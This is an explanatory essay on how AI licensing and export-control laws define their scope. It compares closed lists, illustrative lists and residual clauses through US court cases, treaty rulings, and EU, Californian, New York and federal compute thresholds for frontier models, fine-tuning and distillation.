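# Closed and open-ended scope in controls on AI training and export

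## AI models, export law and the question of scope

The scope provision of a law or treaty sets out which objects, activities and persons the rest of the text covers. In frontier AI regulation, it determines, for instance, whether a company needs a government licence to train a very large model, send a copy of one abroad, or let a foreign customer use one over the internet. Drafters can limit the scope to a closed list of named items, or leave it open-ended by using general words or by empowering an authority to add things the text does not name. Companies can tell in advance whether a closed list applies to them, while open-ended scope lets officials respond to unforeseen techniques and forms of trade but leaves more to their judgement.

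### What a frontier model is

"Frontier model" is a relative term, because a model at the frontier this year will soon be ordinary. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of states that depend on other countries' AI, uses it for the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. A licensing statute needs a firmer test, and a model that meets it is a "covered model". Most drafters have based this test on the amount of computation used in training.

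An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers make one. It is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. Developers first design the arrangement of the operations, known as the architecture, and write it in code. At that point the outputs are nearly meaningless. The developers then feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm measures the quality of the outputs and adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. The weights are the valuable part because architectures and supporting code are often public, and a competitor can reverse-engineer them with much less effort than it takes to train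 new weights. A government would therefore want to control the weights, which are a file of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text, called a token, across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the algorithm corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. The resulting model can continue a passage convincingly but does not reliably follow instructions. Later training changes those weights further. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Anyone who holds the weights can carry out this later training, including a firm that had no part in the pre-training. "Training" can therefore mean a single long run by one company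 or a chain of runs by several companies over some years.

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. For pre-training, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

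Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. A statute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover that run unless the company extended it to about 145 days.

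A fixed threshold also becomes outdated over time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade, and they planned far larger clusters of chips by the end of the 2020s. Because advanced models depend on this hardware, the agency concluded that a government could slow their spread by controlling the finished weights and the chips that large training runs require.

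What a government can do about a model after training depends largely on how the developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive outputs over a network, which is known as remote access. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse some requests and cut customers off. In June 2026, a US order barring foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models led the company to disable both for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

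The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The hardware requirement limits who can do this. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and said it would publish the full set by the end of the month. At one byte per weight, the set takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

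Open-weight models also now have serious capabilities. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 ten tries at attacking a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once, while the best closed models succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent of attempts.

### How US export control works

The main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines its terms. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. An item is dual-use if it has both civilian applications and military, terrorist, mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. "Export" includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an engineer who shows controlled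 source code to a foreign colleague in California has exported it. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, whatever their country of birth.

After an item has been exported, a "reexport" moves it from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" changes its end use or end user within the same foreign country.

Congress attached a statement of policy to these definitions. The government is to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security, foreign policy or international obligations. The statement also calls for controls on both items and "specific activities of United States persons", so the statute has covered conduct as well as goods from the start.

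The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts ECRA into practice through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter works through them in roughly this order:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR at all? Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the answer is yes for nearly everything in the United States, for US-origin items anywhere in the world, and for some foreign-made items with US content or US technology behind them. Published information and software are outside.
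2. Is it on the Commerce Control List? Each entry there has a code, such as 3A090 for certain advanced chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list share the label EAR99.
3. Does the entry call for a licence to this destination, and does an exception apply? A licence is the agency's permission for particular transactions, often with conditions.
4. Does the end use or the end user create a licence requirement of its own? Such a requirement can reach an unlisted item, and is then a catch-all control.

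An item can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without ever needing an export licence, a distinction newcomers often miss. The EAR cover an enormous range of items, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes that only a relatively small percentage of exports and reexports require a licence application. BIS can act quickly to require licences for more of these items because it doesn't need a new statute from Congress.

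### Object, activity and condition

Any scope provision has three parts. The object is the thing the rule controls, such as a model above a compute threshold. The activity is what someone does with it, such as training or exporting. The condition narrows the rule by person, place or purpose. Drafters can close or open each part without changing the other two, as the following wordings from an imaginary statute show.

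| Part | Closed wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" | "such a model, or any other model that the authority designates" |
| Activity | "to train or export" | "to train, export or otherwise make available" |
| Condition | "to a person in a country named in the annex" | "to any person who, in the authority's judgement, poses a risk to security" |

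Open-ended scope is different from broad scope. In its January 2025 framework, BIS required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the weights of the most advanced closed models to any end user in any destination. That condition was very broad, but its scope was closed because a company could tell from the text whether it needed a licence, without an official having to specify anything further. A rule about exports to a single named company would be very narrow, but it would still be open-ended if it covered "any item that the authority specifies".

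Real provisions usually mix closed and open-ended scope. The part of the EAR that specifies which items it covers is nearly unlimited at the first step and mostly a closed list at the second. For activities, Congress wrote that "export" *includes* shipment and release, which leaves room for other acts. The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this in *§ 734.13 Export*, where export *means* a numbered set of acts. The statute and the regulation may therefore give different answers about whether a new kind of transaction counts as an export.

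### A rented model

Suppose a statute's only prohibition is on training or exporting a covered model without a licence. A foreign firm rents access to a covered model from an American developer. The weights stay on a server in Virginia. The firm sends questions and receives answers, and it may well get the same work out of the model as it would from its own copy.

The object part of the statute is met, because this is a covered model, and the statute sets no conditions. The activity part is harder to meet. The developer finished the training earlier, under its licence, and only text has crossed the border since, so on an ordinary reading of "export" the rental needs no permission. A power to designate more models would not change this, because the same would be true of renting those. Only a change to the activity part, or a strained reading of it, would cover the rental.

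If a closed list omits remote access to AI models, the omission is not necessarily a mistake by the legislature. Remote access gives a firm less control over a model than holding the weights would, because the developer can monitor the firm's use and close its account, and the firm cannot remove the safeguards or pass the weights to someone else. Lawmakers might have considered these differences and left remote access out on purpose. They might equally have drafted with downloads in mind and never thought of it. Because the list would be worded the same way in either case, its text does not show whether the omission was deliberate.

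US regulators have already faced a similar problem with chips. BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR for that service, because it ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent time on them in third countries. The agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clear authority over such rentals, but which has not become law.

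In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access anyway. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for, among other things, chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule and notes that the agency's support for the bill seemed to assume it needed new powers. A narrow reading had left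 a gap for several years, and the attempt to fill it without new legislation has left companies unsure what the law is.

In its 2025 framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited ECRA's requirement that rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also have "the flexibility to be adapted". A closed list makes rules more predictable, while open-ended scope makes them easier to adapt. Anyone drafting a law or treaty on frontier AI has to judge whether a closed list would leave gaps serious enough to need dual-use and catch-all powers behind it, and how much those powers would reduce certainty and weaken limits on officials.

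The US government changed course four times on these matters in less than two years:

- January 2025: BIS publishes its AI Diffusion framework, which places the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the framework and suspending enforcement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: the government imposes export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, by the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
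- 30 June 2026: the Commerce Department withdraws those controls, in a letter that Reuters saw and that The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes.
- 19 November 2026: the remote access rule for chips takes effect and formally removes the 2025 control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

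## Closed lists, illustrative lists and residual clauses

Suppose a statute says that "export" *means* sending model weights abroad. This is a closed list with one item, so no other act is an export. If the statute says *includes* instead, the list is illustrative, and sending weights abroad is one example of a wider class of acts that all count as exports. A drafter could also write "sending, carrying or otherwise transferring weights abroad", where "or otherwise transferring" is a residual clause that extends the list beyond the acts it names. Courts have developed rules for telling these forms apart and for deciding how far the open-ended ones extend.

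### "Means" and "includes"

Keith Burgess pleaded guilty to a US cocaine offence that carried at least ten years in prison, or at least twenty for anyone with an earlier "felony drug offense". He had an earlier South Carolina conviction for possessing cocaine, an offence that carried up to two years in prison but that the state classed as a misdemeanour, the less serious category of crime. Congress had written that "felony drug offense" *means* a drug offence punishable by more than a year in prison. Burgess wanted the courts to add a requirement that the state class the offence as a felony.

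In *Burgess v. United States* (2008), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to add a condition to a closed definition, even though the condition would have helped the defendant. It held that, as a rule, a definition that declares what a term "means" excludes any meaning that it does not state. Similarly, if a statute defined "covered model" by training compute alone, a developer could not argue that its large model fell outside the law because it was harmless.

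In *Federal Land Bank of St. Paul v. Bismarck Lumber Co* (1941), the Supreme Court held that "including" introduces an illustration of a general principle and does not limit it. North Dakota wanted sales tax on lumber and other materials that a federal land bank had bought to repair farms in the state. Congress had exempted every such bank from taxation, "including the capital and reserve or surplus therein and the income derived therefrom". North Dakota's highest court thought the exemption covered only capital, reserves and income, but the Supreme Court reversed. It also pointed to an exception for real estate in the same section, which would have been unnecessary if the exemption were limited to the named items.

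Under these two rules, a court would initially expect the Export Control Reform Act's definition of export, which uses "includes", to cover some acts it does not name, and the export regulations' definition, which uses "means", to cover only the acts it names. But Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion in *Burgess*, noted that "includes" is *usually* a term of enlargement, and that context matters in applying any such rule.

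### What a list leaves out

Lawyers often infer that a list's drafters meant to exclude whatever it doesn't name, an inference called *expressio unius*. It is stronger when the items look like an attempt at a full set than when they look like examples that came to mind. If a statute names training and export but not remote access, a court that applies the inference presumes that the legislature left remote access out on purpose.

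On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs. It held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs, partly because the Act's list of powers does not mention them. IEEPA applies when a president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It lists nine things the president may then do to imports, exports and other dealings in property with a foreign interest: investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" importation included a power to tax it.

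Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that Congress named nine powers in IEEPA and that tariffs were not among them. In other statutes, Congress had granted tariff powers expressly and with limits. The nine verbs in IEEPA all describe ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling people who trade with them, and none describes raising revenue. If "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent suggested, Roberts added, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". He also gave weight to the fact that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in about fifty years.

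The government also argued that because a tariff is milder than a ban, a president who may prohibit imports must be able to impose a tariff on them. The majority replied that a tariff is a tax and so differs in kind from the listed powers. The government's argument could easily come up again in AI regulation. On the majority's reasoning, an official with power to ban exports of a model could not assume a power to allow them and take a percentage of the revenue.

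IEEPA has a residual clause, which lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", but it was not enough to authorise the tariffs. The majority contrasted IEEPA with Section 232(b) of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which the president may take "such action" as "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. In 1976 the Court had held that Section 232(b) allowed licence fees on imports. General words that expressly leave a judgement to an official therefore give the government stronger support than a bare "or otherwise".

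The ruling does not carry over directly to export licensing. The majority declined to define the limits of "regulate", and a licence requirement for exporting a model is much closer to the nine verbs than a tax is. The justices were also unusually wary because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Three of them (Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett) also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear words before it finds that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic and political importance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough.

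### How courts narrow residual clauses

A residual clause should block the inference that unnamed things are excluded, since its purpose is to cover some of them. Courts use two related rules to decide which ones it covers. Under *noscitur a sociis*, a word takes a more precise meaning from the words around it. Under *ejusdem generis*, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it.

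*Fischer v. United States* (2024) shows how far these rules can narrow a residual clause. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress made it a crime to alter, destroy, mutilate or conceal a record, document or other object so as to impair its use in an official proceeding. The next subsection applies to anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Prosecutors charged Joseph Fischer under that subsection, accusing him of joining the crowd that invaded the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and delayed the certification of the presidential election. Fischer argued that the subsection covered only interference with evidence.

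Six justices largely agreed with him, holding that prosecutors must prove that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, explained the idea with a sign at a zoo. Visitors must not pet, feed, yell at or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has not broken the rule, because all the examples involve direct interaction with the animals.

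The majority had two main worries about a broad reading. If the "otherwise" clause covered every kind of obstruction, Congress would have had little reason to write the list before it. The clause would also have overridden many nearby offences with lighter penalties. For example, harassing a witness to keep them away from a proceeding carries up to three years in prison, while the "otherwise" clause carries up to twenty. On the narrow reading, the clause still covers forged evidence and interference with witness testimony or intangible information.

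Justice Barrett dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan. She thought the Latin rules suit a string of specific words followed by a catch-all, whereas this statute has two separate offences, each with its own verbs and objects. She imagined a league that suspends any player who punches, chokes or kicks an opponent to remove him from the game, or who "otherwise interrupts, hinders, or interferes with the game". Players who storm the field before a kick have surely broken that rule, even if they hurt no opponent. She also thought that Congress, having just discovered one embarrassing gap, had good reason to guard against others it could not foresee.

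To apply the "same kind" rule, a court must say what the listed items have in common. Barrett's most useful point for anyone drafting a list is her complaint that the majority moved between two answers, physical evidence and a looser category of "other things". A judge has more room to choose the common attribute when the list is shorter or more mixed.

Courts can also strike down a residual clause entirely. In 2008 the Court considered a sentencing law on violent felonies that listed burglary, arson, extortion and the use of explosives, followed by other conduct with a "serious potential risk" of injury. It held that drunk driving was too unlike the examples to count. In 2015 it held that the whole clause was unconstitutionally vague. Vagueness is a particular risk where a breach can lead to prison, so drafters who attach criminal penalties to unlicensed training or export should expect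 judges to be cautious about applying any general phrase to borderline cases.

### Lists in treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out separate rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, a court reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails. Under Article 32, the court may also use supplementary material, mainly the record of the negotiations, to confirm the result or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The convention contains none of the Latin rules, but reading a term in its context can have much the same effect.

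A case between Ukraine and Russia depended on this question. Both are parties to a convention against the financing of terrorism, which defines "funds" as "assets of every kind". The definition also covers documents that prove ownership of such assets, "including, but not limited to", bank credits, cheques, shares, bonds and similar instruments. Ukraine alleged that Russia had failed to stop the financing of armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and part of its case concerned weapons and training.

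The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024) follows the order of the Vienna rules. The judges concluded that weapons and training camps are not "funds". On the text, they accepted that "but not limited to" extended the definition beyond traditional financial assets to things like gold, artwork, oil and cryptocurrency when someone provides them for their monetary value. For context, they pointed to other articles about bank secrecy, fiscal offences and the movement of cash across borders. To establish the treaty's purpose, they relied on its title and preamble, which are about financing rather than support for terrorism in general. They found that the negotiating record confirmed this reading.

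In *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari*, the judge objected that "assets of every kind" covers every kind of asset. He pointed out that the bank credits and cheques are examples of *documents*, so they cannot narrow the word "assets". He also found it arbitrary that a transfer of oil could count as terrorist financing when a transfer of ammunition could not. According to International Law Blog's *Narrow Interpretation of the Term Funds* (2024), Judge Pocar remarked that the Court had in effect read the phrase as "assets of some kind".

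Bhandari's grammatical argument is stronger, but he was in the minority, and negotiators of an AI treaty have to plan for judges who think as the majority did. If the treaty's title and most of its articles are about moving weights across borders, a broad definition may not be enough to cover remote access.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, reproduced in the Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, contains both a closed list and an illustrative list. Article 1 requires a "financial contribution" by a government, "i.e. where" one of several situations exists, such as a direct transfer of funds or a failure to collect revenue that is due. The words "i.e." close the list of situations. Within the entry on direct transfers, "e.g." introduces grants, loans and equity infusions, so these are only examples. Article 3 prohibits subsidies that depend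 on export performance, "including those illustrated in Annex I", the Illustrative List of Export Subsidies. A government cannot escape the prohibition by inventing a subsidy that the annex leaves out, because the general test in Article 3 still applies.

Governments have still tried to read the annex as a closed list. The case summary *Brazil – Aircraft* describes Canada's challenge to Brazilian payments that supported the financing of exported regional aircraft, which led to the first rulings in 1999. Item (k) of the annex treats certain payments towards the cost of export credit as subsidies "in so far as they are used to secure a material advantage" in credit terms. *The End of the A Contrario Argument?* (2008) recounts Brazil's argument that this wording implies that payments securing no material advantage are permitted.

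Brazil lost the dispute, and its argument had a weakness unrelated to the facts about aircraft. A footnote to Article 3 protects only measures that the annex refers to as *not* being export subsidies, and the words Brazil relied on describe payments that *are* export subsidies. Brazil therefore had to argue from the list's silence, which is hard to do when the drafters expressly called the list illustrative. They could have ruled out the argument entirely by stating that nothing follows from an item's absence or from the limits of its description.

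### One clause in four versions

The effect of these rules is easier to see on a single clause. Suppose an imaginary statute forbids any "regulated activity" without a licence and defines that term in one of four ways:

- **Closed:** "'Regulated activity' means training or exporting a covered model."
- **Illustrative:** "'Regulated activity' means any activity that gives a person the use of a covered model, including training or exporting one."
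- **Residual clause:** "'Regulated activity' means training a covered model, exporting a covered model, or any other activity that gives a person the use of one."
- **Closed but amendable:** the closed version, followed by "or an activity that the authority adds by regulation".

The test cases concern a covered model that its American developer has already trained under a licence. In the first, another American firm that lawfully holds the weights fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a special task) with a thousandth of the original compute. In the others, the developer publishes the weights on a website, rents a foreign firm access to the model over a network, or sells itself to a foreign buyer while the weights stay on the same servers. The table shows whether each case would likely need a new licence.

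| Test case | Closed | Illustrative | Residual clause | Closed but amendable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Depends on "training" | Depends on "training" | Depends on "training" | Depends on "training", until the authority adds it |
| Publishing weights | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably, until the authority adds it |
| Remote access | No | Yes | Doubtful | No, until the authority adds it |
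| Sale of the company | No | Probably | Doubtful | No, until the authority adds it |

Fine-tuning gives the same answer in the first three columns because general words about other activities cannot settle what a named activity means. The second firm already had use of the model, so the answer depends on whether a short additional run counts as "training a covered model". A drafter worried about fine-tuning therefore needs a better definition of training.

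Publishing a model's weights is close to exporting them under any reading, because copies end up abroad. The developer could still argue that the people who download the weights do the exporting. The general words in the illustrative version and the residual clause remove that argument, since publication plainly lets other people use the model.

The position of the general words first matters with remote access. In the illustrative version they come first and set the test, and under the reasoning in *Bismarck Lumber* the two examples do not limit it. A foreign customer who rents the model has the use of it, so the developer needs a licence. But a school in Ohio that subscribes to a chatbot also has the use of a covered model, so on a literal reading its supplier needs a licence too. The drafter of an illustrative list has to define the whole class, and can easily define it too broadly.

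The residual clause uses nearly the same general words, but they come after the named activities. The developer's lawyer would suggest that training and exporting each leave someone holding weights they did not hold before, which is true of publication but not of rental. The lawyer would add that almost every export gives somebody the use of a model, so a broad reading would make the mention of exporting unnecessary. The majority reasoned this way in *Fischer*, and the Ohio school makes that reasoning more attractive because a judge will want a way to exclude ordinary subscriptions.

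The government could reasonably respond that the clause states the common attribute, giving a person the use of the model, and that Barrett's dissent supports reading such words as written. It could add that two items are a weak basis for inferring a "kind". A court could rule either way, and a company would not know which reading applied until a court decided.

The sale of the company raises the same difficulty. The buyer gains control of the developer and, through it, the use of the model. But the company still holds the same weights on the same servers, so on the narrow view nothing resembling training or export has happened.

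Compared with the closed version, the residual clause adds a firm answer on publication, which the closed version probably covered already, and a lawsuit over each of the other two. Residual clauses generally have this weakness. They work well against near variants of the named activities, such as a new way of sending the same file. But drafters usually add them to cover activities they have not foreseen, which are likely to differ from the ones on the list.

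Adding more examples can narrow the clause. If the list read "training, exporting, copying, shipping or transmitting", the last four items would all involve moving or duplicating weights, and a judge would find it easier to exclude remote access. One example of a different sort, such as hosting a model for a foreign customer, would widen the clause more than several similar ones, and a drafter who has thought of hosting may as well list it by name.

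The amendable version gives the clearest answer at any given moment, because a company can read the list as it stands. A court may also be more willing to infer that unlisted activities are excluded, since the legislature has provided another way to fill gaps. The weak point is the power to amend. If the authority may add "an activity" with no further guidance, a company could argue after *Learning Resources* that the power extends only to activities comparable to training and exporting. Wording closer to Section 232(b), such as "any activity that the authority considers necessary to control in order to prevent the spread of covered models", would make that argument harder to win, but it would give the company little idea of what the authority might add next.

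## What counts as training a covered model

Engineers call even a ten-minute adjustment of a finished model's weights "training". If a law used the word that broadly, a student who spends an evening adapting a large downloaded model would need a licence or a safety plan. Drafters therefore set a threshold that the model must cross, specify which computing counts towards it, and decide which firm did the training when several were involved.

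### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), Article 51 puts a model in that class if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has them. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, though its provider (the company responsible for the model) can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, using criteria in an annex, including the number of weights, the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users.

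This provision defines its object in open-ended terms, but the figure may determine which models are covered in most cases. Caputo expects this because the definition of a general-purpose model is so vague that it is unclear whether it covers systems as old as GPT-2, and the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate everything that might fall under it.

The Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, so a developer that trains a huge model and keeps it for research has mostly stayed outside their scope. The preamble lists downloads, physical copies and network access as ways of placing a model on the market, so the Act also covers rented models, which an export rule can miss. Training matters mainly for the timing of notification. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it may learn this long before the training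 run ends.

Fine-tuning counts towards the total. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for training, which according to the preamble includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The words "such as" make the list illustrative, so the EU has combined a fixed number with an open-ended list of what counts towards it.

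The guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 set a separate rule for modified models. A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm that cannot find out the original's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission will approach a company's case.

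The one-third rule has a weakness when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose three firms each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they received. Total compute grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, but none of the firms becomes a provider if each measures the compute it added against the model it started from.

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "frontier model", defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The New York act takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

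Both states' laws cover a closed list of activities. A "frontier developer" in California *means* a person who has trained such a model or started to, and only developers have duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, contrasts this with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Under the current laws, a data centre that rents out chips for an unlawful training run has no duties of its own.

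The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers, uses nearly the same definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It has three tiers of developer:

- A frontier developer has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates.
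- A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

An earlier draft exempted any developer with low revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes this as a loophole for well-funded laboratories with nothing yet to sell. It describes the July text as an improvement because the basic duties now begin on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold.

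The July bill's list of activities is long but, for most purposes, closed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covers internal use, it closes the gap that the EU left for unreleased models, at least in an emergency.

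The July text also contains an awkward residual clause. Its compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". But elsewhere the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights would add almost nothing to the total. A compute-intensive method other than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might not count, because it changes the weights but not how the model is deployed. California avoided this problem by leaving "material modifications" undefined. Under the rule in *Burgess*, a court would start from the stated definition, however badly it fits, but might still decide that Congress could not have intended the result.

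On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a reworked version of the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted a week later that the bill text had not yet been published. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that developers of the most powerful models would face continuing independent assessment if they had spent at least $5 billion over 36 months, half the July figure. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A FLOP total cannot describe this activity. The summary does not include the wording needed to tell whether Trahan has fixed the definition of a modification.

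President Trump took another approach in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that officials will use classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which models qualify. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) found that the government had published no definitions or standards for the framework by late June. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The benchmarks would stay secret even once the framework was finished, so a developer could not tell from public documents whether its model was covered.

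That matters less than it would in a licensing statute, because the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. But HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when the government can impose export controls on a model at short notice.

| Test | What makes a model covered | Regulated activities | Does fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Closed: placing the model on the EU market | Yes |
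| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Closed: duties fall on those who train, or start to | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Closed, as in California | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmarks | Voluntary review before release | No total; only performance matters |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | Closed, with emergency orders for development, deployment and internal use | Yes |

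### Hard cases for the verb

**Fine-tuning an open-weight base.** Company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the result a frontier model in California if the original run counts. It is less clear whether anyone is its frontier developer, because California requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. A regulator would answer that B's total includes the original run because the statute requires counting it. B would reply that this requirement applies to the model's total, not the company's. The July FRONTIER text does not resolve this question either.

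Under the EU guidelines, B is the provider of a new model because it used more than a third as much compute as A. If B had used only 10^24 FLOP, it would not have a provider's duties, even if that run had removed all of A's safeguards.

A drafter can also deal with fine-tuning by regulating the release of the modified model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, the American AI Security Act, that would require government review before a covered model's first release and again before a developer deploys it after a substantial modification. The size of the extra training run then matters less, and the dispute is instead over what counts as "substantial".

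**Training on another model's outputs.** Engineers call this distillation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens generated by a much larger model. By the formula given earlier, the training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the larger model uses a trillion weights for each token, generating the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about eleven times as much as the training. Together, the two take less than half of the EU's figure and less than a twentieth of California's.

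The EU total includes the computing used to write the synthetic training text, because the preamble names synthetic data generation. The American totals do not mention it, and someone who buys text from another company's model has not obviously modified anything. None of the texts counts the computing used to train the larger model, which produced most of the ability passed on to the smaller one. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by separately covering a model made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments largely replaced that text with California's.

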